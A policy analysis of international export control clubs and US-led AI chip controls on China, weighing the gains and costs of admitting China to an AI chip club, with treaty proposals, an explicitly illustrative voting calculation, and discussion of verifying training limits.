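Wassenaar's members admitted India even though it has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the treaties in their admission criteria. China has signed that treaty and had adopted most of the missile club's list before applying to join, but it remained outside. Political trust probably explains the difference. The Arms Control Association described India's non-proliferation record as strong, while American officials were still imposing sanctions on Chinese exporters. The United States also wanted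 closer relations with India, and no member of those three clubs was willing to block India's admission.

India chaired Wassenaar's plenary in 2023, six years after joining, and there is no public record of it obstructing the control list. Its admission is only weak evidence of how a rival would behave, because most other members regarded India as a partner. It is better evidence of how much freedom the consensus rule gives members in choosing whom to admit, since they can overlook a criterion for a country they want and insist on it for one they distrust.

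The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the only one of the four clubs in which China has a vote, and the only one India has not been able to join. China objects that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which matters more in a nuclear club than in Wassenaar. Other members shared this objection. Hibbs wrote in 2011 that more governments were reluctant to admit India than had resisted the 2008 exemption. China's rivalry with India and its support for Pakistan give it a further motive, but the club's secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether China is now the only obstacle.

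The United States renewed its public support for India's application in June 2023, without result. India now has similar power over China, because the missile club, Wassenaar and the Australia Group cannot admit China without India's consent.

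## AI chip controls today, with China as their target

The United States writes most of the rules on whether China may buy AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models, and extends some of them to foreign companies. It also has separate understandings with several governments whose companies make essential parts and machines. No export control club decides whether China may buy the chips. Russia and China have no say in the American-led arrangements, so the coalition offers some evidence of how well governments coordinate without their rivals.

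The members of this coalition have no joint control list and no vote on one another's licences. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI whose first signatories included Japan and South Korea. It set out shared aims but did not create an export control club like COCOM or Wassenaar.

### What each government can restrict

The American company Nvidia designs the H200, a powerful AI chip, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies such chips with data. Chip factories depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Washington can stop Nvidia from selling to China without other governments' help, but to keep Chinese companies from making equivalent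 chips, it needs those governments to restrict equipment and memory as well.

Those governments have narrower powers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* compares the laws as they stood in early 2025.

| Government | Main part in the chain | Powers it has used | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, chipmaking equipment | Controls on goods, buyers, uses, services and foreign-made products | Does not make every essential machine or part |
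| Netherlands | Lithography machines | National licensing of chipmaking equipment since 2023 | Needs sanctions law to restrict a named company |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Licensing of 23 types of equipment since 2023 | Its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| South Korea | Memory chips | A law on industrial secrets, used to stop transfers of know-how to China | Narrower powers over named buyers than the United States |
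| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing | Limits on citizens and companies that help China's chip industry | Narrower powers over named buyers than the United States |

All of these governments can put AI chips and chipmaking machines on a national list without Wassenaar's agreement. The Dutch government did so under a clause of EU law that allows national controls for public security, and Japan did so under a 1949 trade law. Russia's veto in Wassenaar therefore does not explain why their controls are looser than American ones. CSIS also points to weak enforcement and to governments' unwillingness to act.

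A national licence requirement can also be easy to avoid. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals. Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal but largely defeated the purpose of the controls.

The US foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment. Since December 2024, a South Korean company that wants to sell high-bandwidth memory to a Chinese chip designer has needed American permission, even if the memory never enters the United States and South Korean law permits the sale. An update to the rule that month also covered foreign chipmaking machines containing any chip made with American equipment, which in CSIS's view means practically every chip on earth. Washington indicated that it might grant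 an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls.

This gives the United States something like its old COCOM veto over many allied sales, but its allies have no equivalent power over American sales to China.

### The understandings with Japan and the Netherlands

In early 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly agreed with Washington to restrict chipmaking equipment. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal left large gaps. It did not bar Dutch and Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, as American law barred US citizens. It also did not restrict named Chinese companies or cover parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore still sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

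The governments also differ over what the controls are for. American officials justified the ban on helping Chinese chip factories by arguing that advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. The allies did not accept this argument. Japan also did not adopt the American practice of refusing licences for China by default, according to a press report that CSIS cites.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The delay arose because each government was changing its own laws, not because any member used a veto.

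Lind and Mastanduno report that the second Trump administration has since asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from servicing machines in China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a Senate proposal to compel allies such as these two to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### American policy from 2022 to the H200 sales

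Before October 2022 the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to buyers openly linked to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial companies. Shell companies could buy the chips and pass them on to the military, so the October 2022 rules covered the whole country. This spared US officials the judgments about each buyer's honesty that Wassenaar's members must make.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower chips for China. The Commerce Department concluded that they were almost as good for training AI models and restricted them in October 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on H800s, one of these slower types of chip. In December 2024, the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, the American list of buyers for whom exporters need a licence.

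In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with easier terms for trusted allies. After protests from industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule a year and a half later, including a control on model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. In the meantime, it withdrew a further proposal in March 2026 and issued guidance that May on exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

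Policy on direct sales to China changed even more abruptly. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. In December, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

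Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing data on 19 November. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Some applications for the other 2.5 million chips may have been pending rather than refused.

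Approval did not guarantee delivery. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first shipments in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

One obstacle was Beijing, which had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the Chinese government, rather than American export law, kept these chips from mainland buyers.

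No ally had a vote on the H200 licences, whereas under COCOM's rules Japan or the Netherlands could have blocked them. Washington was allowing sales of advanced chips to China while asking allied companies to give up Chinese orders for the machines that make such chips. American officials can answer that a chip adds to China's computing power only once, while a machine can produce chips for years, and that they still ban the most advanced chips. But the allies had to accept Washington's judgement about which exports to restrict.

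### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can avoid a ban on buying AI chips by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, supplied Chinese customers this way from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Investigators also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals. Exporters now need a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 750 H200 chips. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked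 data centres. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a high risk of diversion there. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar. A club limited to the main producers of the key machines would also leave them out, although their data centres matter to the embargo.

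Differences within the US government may have delayed action. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. But Bessent did not want tighter controls in general. A few days later, he said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

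### Harder conditions than in the Cold War

Lind and Mastanduno argue that today's coalition has weaker foundations than COCOM had. The United States sees China as a rival superpower, but many of its partners see China as a more distant danger than the Soviet Union was. Those partners also have more to lose, because European and East Asian economies depend more on trade with China than the American economy does.

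China can add to the cost of the controls by retaliating against countries that adopt them. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that Dutch cooperation with Washington would have consequences and that China "won't just swallow this". In 2023, some Japanese politicians and business leaders worried that new controls would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. If the reports about the H20 are right, Chinese pressure has also changed US policy.

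Lind and Mastanduno also expect the controls to keep growing, which would make allied support harder to sustain. The Biden administration promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses. But China deliberately shares technology between its civilian and military industries, so almost any advanced product can look like a military risk. American politicians also compete to look tough on China, and each crisis brings calls for new restrictions. During the Cold War, a 1976 report for the Pentagon led officials to shift their focus from products to the know-how behind them. The report even supported controls on widely used computers because they made Soviet society readier to use advanced technology.

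Events since 2025 support only part of this prediction. The rule on remote access extended the controls, but the H20 and H200 decisions relaxed them. Lind and Mastanduno warned more accurately that Washington would weaken the controls' military purpose by trading them for other concessions. Business leaders made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when Washington tightened and loosened controls as its relations with Moscow changed. Allies now have to plan for the possibility that Washington will drop a control soon after persuading them to copy it.

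Conditions for export controls are better in one respect than in COCOM's time, because a few companies in friendly countries control essential steps in making advanced chips. Lind and Mastanduno treat the industry as close to an ideal case for this kind of pressure. Nobody outside the coalition can sell China an equivalent of ASML's most advanced machine. A formal club is therefore less necessary in the short run, since a handful of governments can impose the most important controls.

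China's position improves with time, though, because its companies can learn to make substitutes for what they can't buy. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, recovered from the first Trump administration's controls, which commentators had called a "lethal blow". It developed its own technology, including an operating system, and expanded into new products. Soviet industry rarely used the Western equipment it obtained to make comparable progress.

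### The case that the controls work

Supporters of the controls can reply that slowing China down is enough. Observers cited by Lind and Mastanduno say the restrictions have left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and with many defective chips. The historian Chris Miller says even effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears". If the most advanced AI has military value, a delay of a few years could still matter a good deal.

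Demand for American chips is some evidence for this view. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies need more and more AI computing power, and the requests to sell them 3.4 million chips suggest that domestic suppliers can't meet that need. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200 chips in the months before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

The requests are an imperfect measure, because exporters may apply to export more chips than their customers will buy, and Chinese companies might prefer Nvidia's chips even if domestic ones were plentiful. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports have also added to any shortage.

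DeepSeek's R1 model so exceeded financial analysts' expectations of a Chinese company that the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, fell 3.1 percent in a day. Its success looks like evidence against the controls, although supporters can blame gaps in the early rules. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 chips behind R1 until October 2023, and DeepSeek reportedly trained an earlier model on chips stockpiled before the 2022 rules, according to CSIS. Lind and Mastanduno expect stockpiles and loopholes to keep China competitive even without the most advanced chips.

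The controls on equipment and memory probably hold China back more than the ban on finished chips does, because they limit how many chips it can make. They also depend most on Dutch, Japanese and South Korean cooperation with Washington.

### China as a supplier

China can also refuse sales. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals essential for strong magnets and many electronic products. American officials said in July 2025 that the resumption of H20 sales was part of talks on rare earths. Coalition members therefore have to consider what China might withhold, as well as the orders they would lose.

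China's legal powers to control exports are now closer to those of the United States than to those of America's allies. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that strengthen the government's economic weapons. Beijing can restrict exports to a particular country, and regulations from October 2024 set out an equivalent of the American Entity List. It can also require a licence for an unlisted product if it thinks the buyer's use would endanger China's "national security or national interests", which the law leaves largely undefined. Most American allies can control unlisted goods only when they might serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes.

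### Proposals for a club without China

Wolf and Weinstein's 2022 proposal for a club of "techno-democracies" is the most detailed plan, and it predates the chip controls. Members could agree on controls aimed at particular countries, companies and uses. Each member would first have to give itself the legal power to impose them, which would close many of the gaps between American and allied law.

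In return, members would remove most export control barriers to trade among themselves, and the United States would stop applying most of its extraterritorial rules to exports from their territory. Wolf and Weinstein advised starting with a control on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes. Many governments already had some form of this control, and Wolf and Weinstein feared that trying to do everything at once would fail. They acknowledged that members would have trouble telling a security measure from trade protection.

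Members would have to harmonise their licensing policies, but the plan gives them no COCOM-style veto over individual sales. Washington could probably still have approved H200 sales after hearing its partners' objections. The plan leaves open which features of COCOM to copy.

*COCOM 2.0* (Bhandari 2024) puts more weight on consultation. Washington sometimes issues rules without telling its allies beforehand, and a new club would let allies comment before rules are issued. Chip companies could attend as observers. Bhandari would also consider admitting countries that make no chipmaking equipment, because Chinese firms may have used subsidiaries in places such as Singapore to get around the 2022 controls. The Megaspeed case strengthens that argument.

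Bhandari recognises that while members debate a control, the companies it targets can stockpile, as Chinese chipmakers did in 2023, and other customers may run short. Giving chip companies a seat is also risky because, although they know the technology better than most officials, they earn money from the sales under discussion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before Washington eased its policy on the H200.

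Neither plan deals directly with the uneven cost of the controls. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the losses its policy imposes on allied economies. This would address the disagreement better than a new voting rule, since Japan and the Netherlands already have the legal power to restrict more equipment and hesitate partly because of the cost to their companies. Under the Senate proposal to compel them, their companies would still bear that cost.

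Compensation would also be hard to calculate. A government could estimate the orders Tokyo Electron loses in a year, but Chinese retaliation might fall on carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with chips. Allies would also need confidence that the policy will last. Park warns that the dispute within the Trump administration over chip sales to China has made American commitments less credible. A Japanese company that gave up Chinese customers in 2023 could see Washington approve the sale of hundreds of thousands of American chips to China three years later.

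## What admitting China to an AI chip club would gain and cost

Three proposals for controlling AI chips internationally differ widely on China's role. One would let China buy the best chips once others had verified its safety commitments. Another would make it joint leader with the United States, and the third leaves its role open.

### Three proposals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for training the most advanced AI models and monitor whether countries met them. Countries in the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that did not meet the standards. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because the United States and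 China are antagonistic, China objects to the chip controls and the West fears espionage. China could still obtain chips by accepting the standards and letting others check its compliance.

The Secure Chips Agreement needs only a few suppliers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield's description doesn't include a voting rule, so it is unclear whether China would get a vote once it met the standards.

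*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe, which could take decades. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries in the treaty would deny AI chips and the machines for making them to countries outside it.

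The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the technical body that handles the treaty's day-to-day operation.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, borrow most directly from Wassenaar. In their proposal, a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would keep a list of controlled chips and classify buyers, while national governments issued the licences. The choice of host matters because China belongs to the United Nations but not to the G7 or the OECD. Al Ramiah and colleagues list China's absence as one of Wassenaar's limitations, but their plan for export controls doesn't specify the members or a voting rule.

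| Proposal | China's role | Membership | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Buyer, once others verify its compliance | Needs five suppliers, all American allies or partners | Not specified |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Joint leader | Open to all states, with the United States and China on the first council | Consensus on the council |
| Compute regime based on Wassenaar | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

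The treaty's consensus rule resembles Wassenaar's, but a deadlock would not leave a technology uncontrolled. If the United States and China failed to agree on a new training limit, the existing ban would stay in force. A veto would protect a strict rule at first, but the rule would gradually weaken as better training methods let developers do more with the permitted amount of computing.

### Admission under each purpose

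If the members want the club to keep China behind in AI, admitting China would defeat that purpose. Members could still refuse to sell chips to China, but China could block additions to the control list and would hear the other members' warnings about Chinese front companies.

The United States is building a coalition of this kind, Pax Silica, without China. It now has 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. In November 2026, ten of the partners, including India, signed a further declaration in San Francisco (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They promised to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, and planned joint working groups (박,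 *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, 2026).

Excluding China could also make an agreement with it unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that if strong export controls and very good cybersecurity preserved the American lead, Washington could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. This depends on the controls holding, which China's progress and the sales of H200 chips make less certain.

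If members want to keep AI chips from dangerous third parties, admitting China becomes more useful as Chinese companies make more of these chips, because a buyer that Nvidia turns away could order from a Chinese supplier instead. Beijing already has its own reasons to restrict AI exports. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but still lets foreigners use them online through a programming interface.

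The members would also need to agree on which buyers are dangerous. The American licence rules for Malaysia and Singapore exist largely to keep chips from Chinese companies, and Beijing has no reason to help enforce them. It might cooperate against terrorists or criminal hackers, much as Russia accepted strict guidelines on shoulder-fired missiles. A club that restricted sales only to such buyers could be useful, but it would not replace the current controls.

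Mutual limits on AI development would not work without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They argue that even a joint halt would last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless the United States and China enforced it globally. Export controls would then target countries outside the agreement.

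Neither government has accepted anything close to a halt, but they have begun to cooperate on smaller matters. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Also in September, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked (AsiaOne, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

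At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, so the two governments can evidently discuss AI risks while one restricts the other's access to chips. Modest agreements like these therefore do not require a shared export control club. A verified limit on training would be much harder to combine with chip controls, because China would be accepting restrictions from a government that was also trying to hold it back.

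### Possible gains

China's membership could bring Chinese chips under a common list, with Beijing promising to require export licences for them. That would give a dangerous buyer fewer alternatives. But China can require licences without joining, as it already does for many items it copied from the clubs' lists. And if each member decided its own licence applications, China could approve every one. Membership would add much more if the rules also required China to consult a government that had refused a sale before approving a similar one.

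Members could also learn more about where AI chips go. Belfield suggests a registry of chip transfers could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None is Chinese, so the registry would miss data centres that use Chinese chips. China could report on those data centres, though other members would have trouble checking its figures.

The club's members would also have to drop Wassenaar's practice of reporting only exports to countries outside the club. Otherwise, once China joined, members would no longer have to tell one another about chip sales to China, which are the sales they disagree about most.

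Membership would also give China less reason to punish Japan or the Netherlands for controls that China itself had accepted. It would not help with controls China rejected, and many other disputes would remain. As Wu notes, Beijing restricted rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, a dispute no chip club could have settled.

Admission might make the controls more legitimate, because Beijing would find it harder to call a club a tool of containment if China were a member. China's complaint about closed clubs has won votes in the UN General Assembly, and *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a wider Chinese diplomatic campaign on AI governance.

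Admitting China might not satisfy other countries, however. Belfield expects critics of a Secure Chips Agreement to object to the division between countries allowed to have the best chips and those that are not, and thinks that large importers such as Saudi Arabia could resent it. Saudi Arabia would still not have a seat if China joined. A council of only the United States and China might seem even less fair to the countries affected by its decisions.

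### Possible costs

Under the consensus rule, China could block controls on any new chip or chipmaking machine. Other members could adopt parallel controls, as governments did to get around Russia's vetoes, but those took years to adopt, and chip companies bring out new products much faster. If members had to use parallel controls for every important update, they would gain little from having a common list.

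Sharing information with China would be risky. As with Russia, refusal notices could become sales leads, and a warning about a front company could reveal how intelligence agencies found it. Members could limit these risks by sharing only the buyer's name and the type of chip, but this would make the warnings less useful.

Inspections add a further risk because they bring foreign officials into data centres that hold valuable AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. They accept both because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that does not share this view has much less reason to accept them.

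Members would also lose some leverage by letting China in, since they could no longer offer admission in return for better behaviour. Belfield's plan would preserve more of that leverage because countries could withdraw access to chips if China stopped meeting the standards. A stockpile would not help China for long, since new generations soon make older chips uncompetitive. This argument is weaker if Chinese companies can make adequate substitutes. DeepSeek's success with stockpiled and slowed-down chips also suggests older hardware can remain useful for some time.

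Admitting China could seriously affect allies, especially Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably oppose its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest covering Taiwan's chip factories with an arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would still give China a vote on the rules for Taiwan's most important industry while Taiwan had none.

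Japan and the Netherlands might also object to admitting China after giving up Chinese orders to support American policy. If the deal gave China more access to chipmaking machines, Japanese and Dutch companies could recover some of that business. But a deal that opened the Chinese market only to Nvidia would add to allies' complaint that they bear the costs of a policy Washington can reverse.

Finally, China could join, obtain chips and then break its promises. Scher and colleagues recognise that because their treaty lets countries keep existing AI chips, a government that openly abandoned it might be able to build superintelligence before others could react. The best reply is that China could use its existing chips even without a treaty, and that inspectors would give other countries some warning. This reply works for a treaty with inspections, but an ordinary export control club has none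 and would offer little protection against such a breach.

### An illustrative calculation

Admitting China would bring more chips under the club's controls but add a veto. In this example, all the figures are invented. Suppose the members supply 85 percent of the world's AI chips without China and 97 percent with it. Once a year, they vote on lowering the threshold above which chips need a licence, and the vote must be unanimous. The founding members all agree 80 percent of the time. When they do, China agrees 40 percent of the time, so admitting China lowers the chance of unanimity from 80 percent to 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent.

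| Illustrative measure | China outside | China inside, with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world chip supply covered | 85% | 97% |
| Chance that all members agree to the update | 80% | 32% |
| Share multiplied by chance | 68% | 31% |

The last row is the share of world supply that members can expect to have under the new threshold after one vote. Admission lowers it by more than half, because the extra coverage is small compared with the effect of the veto. Let *s*₀ be the share covered without China, *s*₁ the share with it, and *c* the chance that China agrees when the others do. Admission raises the expected share only if

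*c* > *s*₀ / *s*₁

With the figures above, China would have to agree about 88 percent of the time. If China made so many more chips that the club covered only 58 percent of supply without it, China would have to agree only about 60 percent of the time. The case for admission therefore gets stronger as Chinese production grows.

This calculation treats an outdated threshold as worthless. If it were instead about three-quarters as useful as an updated one, the two clubs would do equally well, and if it were more useful still, the club with China would do better. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly thresholds go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. With one vote a year at these odds, an update would take 1.25 years on average without China, during which the computing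 needed would fall roughly fourfold. With China, it would take about 3.1 years, and the fall would be roughly thirtyfold. The real difference could be larger, because a government that objects one year will often object the next.

Under majority voting, China alone could not block the update. If it applied the update anyway, the expected share would be 97 × 0.8, or about 78 percent. If it ignored the decision, the club would still cover the other members' 85 percent, and the expected share would return to 68 percent. Under these assumptions, the voting rule matters more than whether China is a member. The calculation leaves out the intelligence and leverage that members might lose.

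A club can also achieve less than its share of world supply suggests. If companies sold 10 million AI chips a year, the 3 percent outside the larger club would be 300,000 chips, enough for a dangerous buyer that wanted 20,000.

### How far the Russian precedent applies

Russia was economically weak when it joined Wassenaar in 1996, and it wanted admission enough to promise limits on its arms sales to Iran. It was a major arms exporter but not a leading supplier of advanced chips, so it had little influence over the chip trade except through its vote. China is a major buyer of AI chips, makes its own, and is the main target of the existing controls.

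These differences make China harder to bargain with. It already copies much of the clubs' lists without being a member, and it can threaten other countries' supplies of rare earths. Access to chips may not be a strong inducement either, since Beijing has limited even its imports of the H200. The members could still offer more advanced chips or chipmaking machines, but a club meant to keep China behind would most want to withhold those.

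The political sequence would also be different. COCOM's members had decided to end their embargo against the Soviet bloc before they invited Russia into talks on its successor. The United States has relaxed some chip controls on China and tightened others, but it still aims to stay ahead. Admitting China now would give the target of the controls a vote on them, which Wassenaar's founders did not do with Russia.

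China's larger economy could also make it a more cautious member. It trades far more with the chip suppliers than Russia did in the 1990s, so it would have more to lose if they responded together to a broken promise. But the suppliers would also have more to lose, so some might prefer to overlook the breach.

The Russian precedent is most useful as a warning about the consensus rule, which would give China the same power over the list that Russia has, whatever the differences between them. Russia's arms deliveries to Iran and China's reactor sales also show that a promise made to gain admission may not hold afterwards. For a club based on mutual limits, the Soviet Union's part in founding the nuclear suppliers' group is a better comparison, because Moscow and Washington both feared the spread of nuclear weapons. It is not yet clear that Beijing and Washington fear advanced AI enough to accept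 comparable limits on themselves.

### Rules that could limit China's veto

The members would have the most influence over China before admitting it, so they should settle the important commitments then. They could require China to publish how many AI chip licences it grants and refuses, and to report its exports for two years before it gets a vote. They could also put its promises in a public accession document, since Russia and China made earlier promises about Iran and Pakistan in private.

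China and the other members could also agree at the start on a formula for updating thresholds, so that later changes would not need a new vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting a limit on computing power when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing power than earlier models needed. The formula would not help with an unforeseen type of chip, and members would have to agree on how to measure performance.

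For other changes to the list, members could replace unanimity with a two-thirds majority, or require at least two objections to block a proposal. China could not then block an update alone. The United States would have to accept the same rule, and American officials have valued their veto in the existing clubs. Governments that lose a vote may also fail to enforce the result. Majority voting is therefore better suited to deciding what needs a licence than which licences a government must refuse.

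Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would partly avoid deadlock. The head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. China could therefore end a stricter limit by withholding its approval. The treaty could weaken this veto further by keeping emergency changes in force until the council voted to remove them. Either government might then be unable to remove a limit it considered mistaken, so both would probably be cautious about appointing the official with this power.

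The members should also write a suspension rule before China joins, since under consensus they could not add one later without China's agreement. The rule could remove a member's vote and its access to confidential reports if, for example, three-quarters of the others found that it had broken a specific commitment. China would probably insist that the same rule apply to the United States. Suspension could stop a member from obstructing the club, but it would not recover chips or information the member had already obtained.

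The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could also keep an inner group to continue coordinating controls on chipmaking machines and exchanging intelligence. A wider club that included China could deal with sales to third parties and reports of lost or stolen chips. This would protect the most sensitive information and avoid giving China a veto over controls aimed at it. China already objects to closed clubs, and might decide that such limited cooperation was not worth joining for.

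A limit on training also needs verification, because a government could report its exports accurately while secretly using its own chips to break the limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method that governments could use immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Data centres could also record what the chips were doing, and inspectors could check the records by repeating some of the work in a facility that both sides trusted. They think such a facility would be hard to establish.

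In the draft treaty, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. Since the council decides by consensus, either China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The treaty allows both countries to gather intelligence independently, which would reduce the damage from a blocked inspection. A stronger rule would let an inspection go ahead unless most of the other members voted to stop it, but the first council has only two members and would need to be larger for this to work.

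More advanced technology could make inspections less intrusive, but it is not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. These include on-chip meters that count calculations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Software can identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data centre operators cooperate, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

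Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. By then, chip production may be less concentrated, and the present suppliers may no longer be able to insist on the technology. Ansari argues that the controls need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Until chips with these controls are common, an agreement with China would have to rely mainly on inspectors who could enter data centres in both countries.
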